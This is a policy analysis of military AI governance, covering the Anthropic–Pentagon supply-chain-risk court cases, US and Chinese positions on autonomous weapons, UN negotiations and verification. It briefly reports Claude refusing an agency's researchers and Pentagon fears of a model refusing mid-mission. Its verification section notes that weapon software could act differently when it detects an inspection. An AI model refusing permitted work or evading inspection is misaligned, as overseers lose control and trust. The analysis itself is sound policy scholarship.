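On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) says it was the first time the government had applied this label to an American company. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because Hegseth had relied on two laws.

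| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law | A military procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: the judge temporarily blocked the label | 8 April: the court refused to suspend the label |
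| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks this label | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the record justifying the government's actions was "slim". The government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Lin found that the label was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements about AI policy.

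The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result under the broader law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges found the Pentagon's concern reasonable and did not require a hostile motive. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would violate its terms. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic could influence the model through training or updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this law also required malicious intent.

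The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures before imposing the label but considered the error harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. No ruling on the request had become public by early December, so the September judgment stands for now.

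### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders must know before an operation that their software will work. If a model refuses a task mid-mission, people may die while officers look for a replacement. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a company's executives. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made this point after the April ruling, saying that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state outlet. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

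Anthropic's best argument is that a company should be able to say what its product is not safe or suitable for, and that the government can buy from someone else if it disagrees. Its lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former officials. They warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it labeled a supply risk.

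The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to avoid depending on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with an operation, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors from using that supplier for unrelated work. Anthropic's argument supports its right to refuse a sale, but one company's refusal will not keep AI out of autonomous weapons if a competitor accepts the contract.

The phrase "any lawful use" can cover autonomous weapons that comply with the law of war, because no American law specifically bans autonomous weapons. The remaining limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the deputy secretary can waive in part and the Pentagon can rewrite. Someone who thinks elected governments rather than companies should set these limits therefore has a good reason to want Congress to legislate.

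Anthropic's prohibition on autonomous weapons also would not have ruled out the military's reported use of Claude in the Iran war. If a person approved each target that Maven and Claude recommended, the software was supporting a human decision. The disputed clause addressed the danger of weapons acting without human approval, not the danger of outdated intelligence, which was behind the Minab strike.

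### Bills in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a rule on human control of AI in its version of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also prohibit using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States.

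The rule would go further than Directive 3000.09 by applying to the planning of attacks, so it could cover targeting software that the directive may exclude. But the bill does not define the judgment it requires. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the AI provisions, said that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm", yet a commander could meet the bill's standard hours before an attack and never see the target. The main benefit would be that the Pentagon could no longer drop the standard by revising its own policy.

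The bill would also put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons. Lawmakers might learn more about whether the reviews work from these reports than from the general standard, since the reports would show which approved weapons had failed and how. Horowitz, who was not worried about the directive's rewrite, said "Congress could make a difference" by passing a law that made people central to decisions about force.

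The full Senate had not debated the bill when NOTUS reported on it, and in October National Law Review still described the final version as unsettled. If the final version omits the human-judgment rule, the standard will remain a Pentagon policy, which the defense secretary could change and then take up to 30 days to tell Congress.

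## What China has said about autonomous weapons

In December 2016 China told the UN talks that it supported a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modelled on the CCW's existing ban on blinding laser weapons. Its later papers are proposals and policy statements that create no legal duties, but they show what Beijing is willing to put in writing and how that has changed.

### The 2018 call for a ban on use

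In April 2018, China took two positions within a few days. According to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018), the position paper China submitted before that month's talks did not repeat its 2016 call for a protocol. The position paper asked for "full consideration" of existing legal norms and opposed any prejudged outcome that might impede AI. On 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

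When campaigners asked the Chinese delegation what the ban would cover, it said China supported banning the use of the weapons but not their development or production, according to Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign still added China to its list of states that wanted a ban, which reached 26 that week. China was the only permanent member of the UN Security Council in favour, as France, Russia, Britain and the United States all rejected negotiating new law.

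A ban on use would let the PLA design an autonomous swarm, build thousands of drones for it and train units to launch them. Because owning the swarm would be legal, other countries would have nothing to inspect and would have to plan for the possibility that China would break its promise in a war. On the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took this as a sign that the diplomacy was unlikely to stop Beijing from building such weapons. The contest did not contradict the proposal, though, because the proposed ban would not cover development.

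Bans on use can still be worth having. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons decades before a treaty banned their production, and the blinding-laser protocol covers use and transfer but not development. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce. Investigators can test soil for gas or examine a soldier's eyes for laser injuries, but they can't tell from a crater whether a person approved the strike.

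### The 2021 paper on military AI

China's next major paper covered military AI in general, which could include targeting software as well as weapons. The *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for weapon systems to be "under human control" and, less strictly, for efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". An operator who watched a weapon and could stop it would meet both demands. The paper does not call for a person to approve each attack, so its position is closer to "on the loop" than "in the loop".

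The paper would not ban any particular weapon, and it assumes that countries will keep developing advanced ones. It asks them to show "self-restraint" in AI research, avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences, train operators, and treat people as ultimately responsible. It addresses "countries" in general and does not describe China's own practices.

A drone that lost its link over the Taiwan Strait would have trouble meeting either China's demand that such weapons can be suspended or the American requirement that AI be "controllable".

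### The 2022 proposal for two categories

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is its most detailed proposal. It proposes that states consider a treaty against "unacceptable" weapons, meaning those with all five of the characteristics China listed in 2018. Almost no real weapon has all five. The model for the treaty is again the blinding-laser protocol. The paper does not specify whether the treaty would cover development or only use.

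For "acceptable" weapons, which people can suspend at any time, China supports regulation but wants countries to choose their own measures "based on their own national situation". The only common prohibition would therefore cover weapons that hardly anyone wants, and each government would write its own rules for the weapons militaries are building. The paper also warns that general prohibitions or restrictions could undermine countries' legitimate defences.

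The paper's account of why militaries want autonomy is in tension with its test for acceptable weapons. China says the main purpose of autonomy is to reduce a weapon's dependence on people and outside resources, so that it can adapt and survive in combat. But a weapon that people can suspend at any time, as the test requires, still depends on a link to those people. The test is therefore harder to pass for weapons that better serve autonomy's main purpose.

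Seven European states proposed a different division that year. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, they wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. Their proposal might outlaw a weapon that no one could control even if it distinguished soldiers from civilians, while China's would not ban such a weapon because it was not indiscriminate.

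Some parts of the Chinese paper could lead to stricter rules. China asked for more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, and wanted the experts to distinguish weapons that attack people from those that attack equipment. The ICRC bases its proposed ban on the same distinction, but China raised it only to clarify the discussion and proposed no rule based on it.

### From ethics to the 2025 white paper

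In November 2022 China gave the CCW another paper, on the ethics of AI in general. Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, told the meeting that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, according to Xinhua (2022). China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* lists among its highlights a call for governments to put ethics first and improve their rules. The August working paper had similarly suggested that countries could prioritize ethical norms because the technology was changing so quickly. Such norms are easier to update than a treaty, although countries can also ignore them more easily.

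China's State Council Information Office published the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* on 27 November 2025. It was China's first separate white paper on arms control in two decades, according to Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. The white paper claims that China "never engages in any form of arms race". For AI and other emerging fields, it calls for the UN to help produce a framework that all countries can join, and it argues that rules written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal ones. This could describe the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, though the passage names no agreement.

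The white paper shows that China will ask for a binding treaty when it wants one. For outer space, the State Council Information Office calls a legally binding arms control agreement "the fundamental solution" and cites a draft treaty that China and Russia first submitted in 2008.

China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW and dated the same day as the white paper, is much less ambitious about autonomous weapons. It calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum" for the subject and says the expert group should continue its discussions and make "substantive progress as soon as possible". It doesn't mention a ban or the two categories. It links China's proposals to the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in September 2025, but adds no limit on any weapon. It lists the 2021 position paper and the 2022 ethics paper as examples of China's earlier contributions, but not the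 proposal to prohibit "unacceptable" weapons. That omission is only weak evidence of a retreat, because the paper is two pages long and much of it is about landmines.

China did not block the UN experts' report of September 2026, which describes lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) more broadly than China does. A Chinese proposal that used the broader description would be much better evidence of a change in policy.

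### Does Beijing want real limits?

Analysts have interpreted this record in several ways. One is that Beijing sincerely wants limits. It supported a binding protocol when every other permanent member of the Security Council opposed new law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that China has consistently told the UN experts that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control to comply with the law of war. A narrow ban might also be a sensible start in a forum that needs consensus, because states could agree to ban the worst weapons first and add others later.

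China has also accepted burdensome limits on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans their development and production as well as their use. The State Council Information Office reports that international inspectors had carried out 701 inspections in China under the convention by the end of 2024, more than in any other member state. Software is harder to inspect than a chemical plant, so China could sincerely support limits on autonomous weapons without knowing how to verify them.

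But a ban on weapons with the five characteristics would not stop the PLA from doing anything it might want to do, so it is not a real limit. China has not proposed a broader ban since 2022 or a way to verify the narrow one. The requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon would restrict the PLA much more, but China would leave each country to enforce it.

Another interpretation is that China wants to restrain others while it catches up. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, judges that China has not overtaken the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap. In the 2021 paper, China asks major countries in particular not to seek "absolute military advantage", a limit that would constrain the leader more than the country behind it. It also opposes "man-made barriers" in science and technology, and removing American export controls would help it catch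 up. Kania suggests that Beijing may also want to put pressure on democracies, where public opinion has more influence over weapons policy. She notes that the PLA traditionally treats law partly as a weapon for making an opponent's actions look illegitimate.

This explains China's general language about military AI better than its proposals on LAWS. The narrow ban would hardly restrict American weapons either. A government that mainly wanted to restrain the Pentagon would probably have chosen a definition like the ICRC's, which covers the weapons the Pentagon might use over Taiwan, and let Washington take the blame for rejecting it. A ban on use alone would also let the United States keep building these weapons and extend its lead.

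The third interpretation is that China keeps its position vague to preserve its options. Kania calls this strategic ambiguity, and Stokes told a US congressional commission in 2024 that China's policy leaves open the possibility of developing and fielding LAWS if the technology matures. This interpretation fits China's two positions of April 2018 well. It also fits the 2022 paper, which leaves some weapons, including the jammed drone, in neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category.

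Kania quotes a 2011 PLA dictionary that defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The Chinese military had this practical definition years before China's diplomats wrote theirs. A weapon that fits the dictionary's definition distinguishes between targets, so it would not be indiscriminate, and China's proposed treaty would not ban it.

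Vagueness can also have more innocent causes. China's diplomats may not know what the PLA is building, or the two may disagree. Many governments are unsure what to do about a technology that changes every few months, and the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague too. Still, the desire for flexibility explains more of the record than the other two interpretations do. It accounts for China's support for a ban, the ban's narrowness, and China's preference for national rules. Some Chinese officials could still be sincere, since a diplomat can want a treaty while the PLA makes sure that the treaty wouldn't restrict it.

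Beijing may limit autonomous weapons for reasons that have little to do with the UN. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons in battle, because the technology was unreliable and the Party insisted on central control. If she is right, the PLA might keep people in control of its weapons even without a treaty. But the Party could drop that limit if its interests changed, and other countries might not find out until a war.

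### What is known about China's domestic rules

China is legally required to review new weapons because it is a party to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This duty applies to autonomous weapons, but a state can carry out the review in secret. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews.

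China's 2021 position paper and its 2022 and 2025 working papers do not explain how China carries out this duty for autonomous weapons. They name no reviewing body, testing standard or official who must approve a weapon. The 2021 paper tells countries to observe "national or regional ethical norms" but does not identify China's. The 2022 working paper says the people who develop and use these weapons must receive systematic training, without describing the training PLA personnel receive.

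The PLA's binding combat regulations are not public, and they could include a detailed approval procedure that foreigners have never seen. A procedure could also exist in Chinese regulations that diplomats have not cited at the UN. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude that the PLA has no rules. They also cannot assume that a secret procedure exists just because a large military would be foolish not to have one, and the secrecy around Chinese military AI leaves them little other evidence.

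Beijing describes its controls in some other fields. The 2025 white paper says that the Central Military Commission has highly centralized command of nuclear forces, and an annex lists Chinese laws on non-proliferation and export controls. China could publish a similar outline for autonomous weapons without revealing how any particular weapon works, but its UN papers do not include one. The omission suggests a preference for secrecy more than an absence of rules, though it is weak evidence of either.

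### How open is each government?

The United States is much more open than China about its procedure. *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), a US paper for the UN experts, included the Pentagon's internal definitions. China has been more willing to support a ban.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Role for people | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Human control", with efforts to ensure people can suspend the weapon |
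| Who approves a weapon | Named senior officials, at two stages | Not identified in its UN papers |
| Results of reviews | Not published | Not described in its UN papers |
| Binding treaty | Opposed | Supported in 2022 for weapons with all five characteristics |

American openness has limits. The Pentagon has published neither the revision of Directive 3000.09 that was due in September 2026 nor its April targeting doctrine, and officials have not confirmed whether the country is developing lethal autonomous weapons. A published procedure also restricts little if officials can use it to approve almost anything. The main advantage of publishing it is that outsiders can criticise it and compare it with what the Pentagon does, and Congress can require the Pentagon to report waivers.

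China has a different idea of what a government should disclose. On nuclear weapons, the white paper argues that openness about "intentions and policies" has the most practical value. By that reasoning, China's support for human control of autonomous weapons should reassure other countries even if they cannot check how the PLA enforces it. The Jamestown Foundation says China embraces transparency selectively and on its own terms. Intentions matter, but a rival cannot inspect them and will usually plan for the weapons it thinks the other side has.

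Suppose both countries built a swarm that could hunt warships without a radio link. Neither government's public position would rule out its own swarm. Outsiders could learn from the Pentagon's published rules which officials had to approve the American swarm and what they had to check, but not what they decided. The Chinese swarm would fail the test for acceptable weapons, but the proposed ban would not cover it, and outsiders would not know whether anyone had reviewed it.

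## Negotiations at the United Nations and between Washington and Beijing

Neither Washington nor Beijing has ruled out a ship-hunting swarm that operates without a radio link, so campaigners and most other governments want a treaty that would apply to both. The most widely supported design is a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons completely and regulate the rest, for example by limiting what they may attack, where, and for how long.

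### Which weapons each tier would cover

A single ban broad enough to cover drones that find and attack people on their own would probably also cover the Phalanx ship-defence gun, which navies will not give up. A two-tier treaty would avoid that problem by banning some weapons and restricting others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", and the Red Cross and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots favour the same structure. More than 100 states have called for new binding law, but they may not agree on which weapons to ban and which to restrict.

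The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot predict. Stop Killer Robots would ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In its 2022 paper, China divides autonomous weapons into two categories, but almost no real weapon falls into the one it would ban.

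Under the Red Cross's proposal, the swarm of 40 drones that searches for warships for two hours without a communications link could be lawful, provided its users could predict its behaviour and kept to limits on area and time. Under the campaigners' proposal, its legality would depend on whether a commander who set those limits before launch had meaningful control. The Pentagon would say the commander did, but many campaigners would disagree.

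American policy is closer to the second tier than American diplomacy suggests. Directive 3000.09 already requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. The first tier would restrict Washington more, since senior officials can approve weapons that select people as targets under the current directive. A treaty would also stop the Pentagon from changing the rules by rewriting its directive.

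### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. Countries usually vote on them twice, once in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and again in the full Assembly.

| Year | For–against–abstaining | United States | China | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
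| 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained | Governments' views and a report by the Secretary-General |
| 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained | Informal talks in New York in 2025 |
| 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Finish the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026, First Committee only | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained | Negotiations on rules |

The first two results come from the UN's roll calls on the General Assembly resolutions *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The third comes from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 tally comes from a news agency report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, and may change when the full Assembly votes. In 2025 the committee voted 156–5–8, according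 to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and eight more states voted in favour a few weeks later.

The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as additional sponsors. This is almost certainly a cataloguing error, because China abstained in the vote and Russia voted against.

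The American vote changed after President Trump returned to office, and the new administration is probably the main reason. The text had also become more demanding, which may also have contributed. In 2023 the Assembly asked for little more than a report, while in 2025 it asked states to prepare for negotiations. But the United States also switched from yes to no on a resolution about military AI in general, and *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the text it had supported in 2024 as similar.

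The American delegation said the military AI resolution risked creating "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. This explanation did not concern the separate resolution on autonomous weapons, although readers sometimes apply it to that vote. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) describes the session as part of a broader American turn against UN disarmament texts, including one on an arms race in outer space that the Assembly had adopted without a vote since 2020.

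The United States told the committee in 2025 that the CCW's expert group was the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons. That position doesn't explain its vote well, because the resolution called on the CCW's members to finish the group's work.

China's abstentions are harder to explain, since Beijing has submitted several papers to the UN in favour of some kind of limit. It abstained even in 2023, when a yes vote would have committed it to almost nothing. It may not have wanted the subject taken outside the CCW, but that explanation fits the 2025 text poorly for the same reason. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China has maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Abstaining every year is an easy way to do that, because China avoids both the blame for opposing a popular text and the commitment of supporting it.

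### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. They met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, so the conference had to decide whether to turn them into a treaty.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. According to the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine, which summarises The Guardian, they wanted to finish within a year. Washington proposed a five-year process that would end in a non-binding text.

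Russia stopped the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. AFP reported that it objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a narrower account from the German agency DPA, in which Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session and no other state supported it. The dispute forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). It also kept the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the convention, which is part of a review conference's purpose.

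### Who blocked a treaty mandate?

The news accounts disagree about who was to blame, mostly because delaying a conference is different from opposing a treaty.

Russia did far more than anyone else to delay the talks. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Russian delegation deliberately obstructed the talks and did not act in good faith, while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept. The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times, also attributes most of the obstruction to Russia.

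The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaama Press. Because the CCW works by consensus, either of them or Russia could have blocked the seven-state proposal alone. The conference would have run more smoothly without Russia, but the United States and Israel would still have had to give way. It is therefore fair to blame Russia for most of the lost time, but not to blame it alone for the lack of a treaty mandate.

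Some American opposition came earlier and attracted less attention. RBC-Ukraine reported in September that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours in Geneva amending the draft text. They reportedly removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected military targets before a strike. If this account is right, the two countries weakened the draft before the conference began.

The positions of some American allies are less clear. Antena 3, citing the Guardian, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. France and Germany may have supported a treaty in principle and accepted something weaker during the week, but the reports don't establish that.

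China did not join the open opposition. Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine both cite The Guardian as reporting that China expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to accept one, but neither quotes a Chinese delegate. Willingness is weaker than support, and China could support a protocol that banned only weapons with its five characteristics without giving up anything. It had abstained a month earlier when 163 states asked for negotiations. China seems to have been content to let a treaty process begin, without having accepted the limits that most of the treaty's supporters want.

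### The two-year mandate

The compromise instructs the expert group to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument by 2028. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol, according to Anews. The timetable is closer to the one year the seven states wanted than to the five Washington wanted. The conference postponed the more important decision of whether the rules will be binding.

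Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favorably. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, expects the work to help distinguish weapons that states should ban from those they should regulate. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

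The optimists are partly right, because the experts now have a deadline and a text to write, whereas before they had only elements to discuss. Their weakest argument is that a binding treaty remains possible, since that was also true before the conference, and each state that opposed a treaty will still be able to reject one in 2028.

The CCW has not restricted a new kind of weapon since the 1990s. A claim relayed by Antena 3 that it has produced no new weapons law in 30 years overlooks a 2003 protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions. Frustrated states could negotiate elsewhere by majority vote, as they did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008, and would probably get stronger rules that way. But the United States and China could decline to join, and a treaty that neither joined would have little effect on a war over Taiwan.

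### The military AI summits

Governments have also discussed military AI at a series of summits that began in the Netherlands. The summits' texts are voluntary, cover AI in armed forces generally, including targeting software, and are separate from the American-led Political Declaration.

| Summit | Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
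| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | Endorsed | Declined |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Principles for military AI | Declined | Declined |

Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the 2026 summit signed its principles, which included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. About 60 had endorsed the Seoul blueprint.

Judging by the timing, neither country seems to have stopped signing the summit texts because the other had. China declined in 2024, while the United States was still endorsing them, and the United States had started voting against UN resolutions on military AI before it refused to sign in 2026. The change of administration is a simpler explanation for the American shift. The two governments have still lost common ground, since in 2023 both could at least sign the same general statement.

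### Talks between Washington and Beijing

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest promise the two countries have made together. According to the White House, both leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear promise would not affect the ship-hunting swarm. The broader sentence about military AI could cover it, but "prudent" is too vague for anyone to prove a violation. The leaders also set up no way to verify either part. The statement still has some value, because each government has told the other at the highest level that it will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

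A year later the General Assembly demanded human control over all nuclear command, control and communications, including systems that use AI. Nine states, including the United States but not China, voted against the resolution. It covered far more than the decision to launch, and Britain and France also opposed it, so the American vote does not mean that Washington had withdrawn its promise. But the vote makes it harder to turn the Lima statement into a wider agreement.

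On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name suggests a focus on very advanced AI rather than drones. Neither the channel nor the dialogue appears to limit any conventional weapon, though officials could discuss weapons in either.

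During the Geneva conference, the American delegation said that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. If so, talks between the two countries' leaders have moved beyond the nuclear issue they addressed in 2024. However, this is an American account of a private conversation, and the same delegation was declining a binding treaty.

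The September agreement called for another exchange by November. The leaders' conversation might count as that exchange, or officials might have met separately, but neither is confirmed. If the two governments held a dialogue on AI in private, there would be little public evidence of it.

### Why verification is hard

Even if the two governments agreed that a person must approve each target, an inspector could count a country's drones and open one up, and still not know whether the country was following the rule.

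A drone might carry a camera, software that recognises warships, and a program that waits for an operator's approval before the drone dives. An engineer could delete the approval step and load the new version without changing the drone's appearance. Twenty technicians, spending five minutes on each drone, could convert 2,000 of them in a little over eight hours. Inspectors checking the drones the day before would have found all of them compliant.

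Negotiators could try to ban the capability instead of the behaviour. The expert group's working description is already based on what a system can do. But almost any guided drone that recognises targets might gain the capability after an update, so a strict reading would cover a large share of modern weapons. If the test considers only a drone's current setup, inspectors can't be confident that the drone will remain compliant.

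Reading a drone's code would help inspectors check compliance, but it would also show the other side how the drone recognises a destroyer, which could help them design better decoys. Both militaries therefore have a reason to refuse inspection even if they intend to comply.

### Logs of human approval

One remedy is for each weapon to record who approved an attack, when, and what they saw on the screen. The government could hand over a digital fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later altered them. It could keep the records secret until an investigator asked to see a few.

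Sampling would then be quite effective. If a military carried out 1,000 strikes and 50 had no human approval, investigators who checked 50 strikes at random would have a better than 90% chance of picking at least one of the unapproved ones, though they would still have to recognise it. The fingerprint shows that nobody changed a record after handing over the code, but it cannot show that the record was true, because software could just as easily record an approval that no operator gave.

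A genuine approval may also involve little human judgment. A log would record approvals from a reviewer who clicked through hundreds of recommendations without reading them. For a jammed drone, the log might contain only the commander's decision to release it against a class of ships. Neither government is likely to show the other its strike records during a war, so the rule would mainly have an effect afterwards.

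Logs would be more useful inside each military. A commander who trusts the logs can use them to find careless reviewers and faulty software, even if Beijing and Washington never exchange any.

### Inspection of tests

Inspectors could instead watch a weapon in a trial. For example, they might cut a drone's communications link, put a target in front of it and see whether it holds fire. This would reveal an honest mistake, such as software that treats a lost connection as permission to continue.

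The trial would be much less effective against cheating. Engineers could bring a special version of the software, or write software that behaves differently when it detects an inspection. Inspectors could reduce the first risk by comparing the tested software's fingerprint with those of the software on drones they picked at random from ordinary units. That would require access to military bases and a way to read the drones' memory that their owner could not fake.

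Frequent updates, like those in Ukraine, would weaken even this arrangement. Each new version has a new fingerprint, so inspectors would have to repeat the trial, which a military at war would not wait for, or accept the owner's assurance that the changes were harmless.

### Limits on numbers, range or area

A treaty could also limit things the other side can observe, rather than software. A rule covering every armed drone above a certain size, for example, would apply whether or not a person was in control.

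A treaty limit on the number of small drones would be hard to verify because the drones fit in ordinary containers and factories can turn civilian models into weapons. Satellites can find launch vehicles more easily. China's Atlas launcher carries 48 drones, so 100 launchers could send up 4,800 at once. That total excludes any drones stored for later launches.

Range is somewhat easier to estimate from a drone's size, engine and fuel, but a common limit would affect the two countries unequally. Under a 300-kilometre limit, Chinese drones could still reach Taiwan from the mainland, but American drones could not reach it from Guam, which is more than 2,500 kilometres away. Washington would probably prefer a limit on numbers because Chinese industry can build more drones. Each government would rightly find the other's preferred limit unfair.

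Limits on where drones may operate are probably the easiest to monitor in peacetime. The two militaries could agree to keep armed uncrewed vessels and aircraft out of a busy shipping lane, and radar or patrols could detect many violations as they happened. Observers might still struggle to tell armed drones from unarmed ones, so the rule might have to exclude all military drones, including the reconnaissance drones that help each side see what the other is doing. Beijing, which claims Taiwan, might reject any treaty that sets boundaries in the Taiwan Strait. If it did agree, the zone could prevent some dangerous encounters before a war, but either side could send in its drones once a war began.

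## Accidents and escalation in a crisis

In a hypothetical crisis, two uncrewed, armed patrol boats, one American and one Chinese, meet in the Taiwan Strait before any war has begun. Each sends video to a command post and may fire without approval only in self-defence. The Chinese boat turns sharply towards the American one. This could lead to a fight that neither government wants if a machine fires by mistake, if the two automated forces react to each other faster than leaders can step in, or if leaders misread what a machine did.

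### Three dangers in one encounter

Mistaken fire is the simplest kind of accident. A Chinese boat could turn to avoid a fishing net, and an American boat's software could classify the turn as a ramming attack and fire. The fault would lie in the software or with the people who set its threshold for self-defence too low, and better testing might have caught it.

The fighting can then escalate without any further fault. The Chinese boat returns fire, as its designers intended. Other Chinese boats share its data and treat every nearby American vessel as hostile, and American drones respond to them. If each response takes two seconds, the two forces can make 30 moves in a minute. An officer who needs five minutes to reach someone with the authority to stop the fighting will probably be too late.

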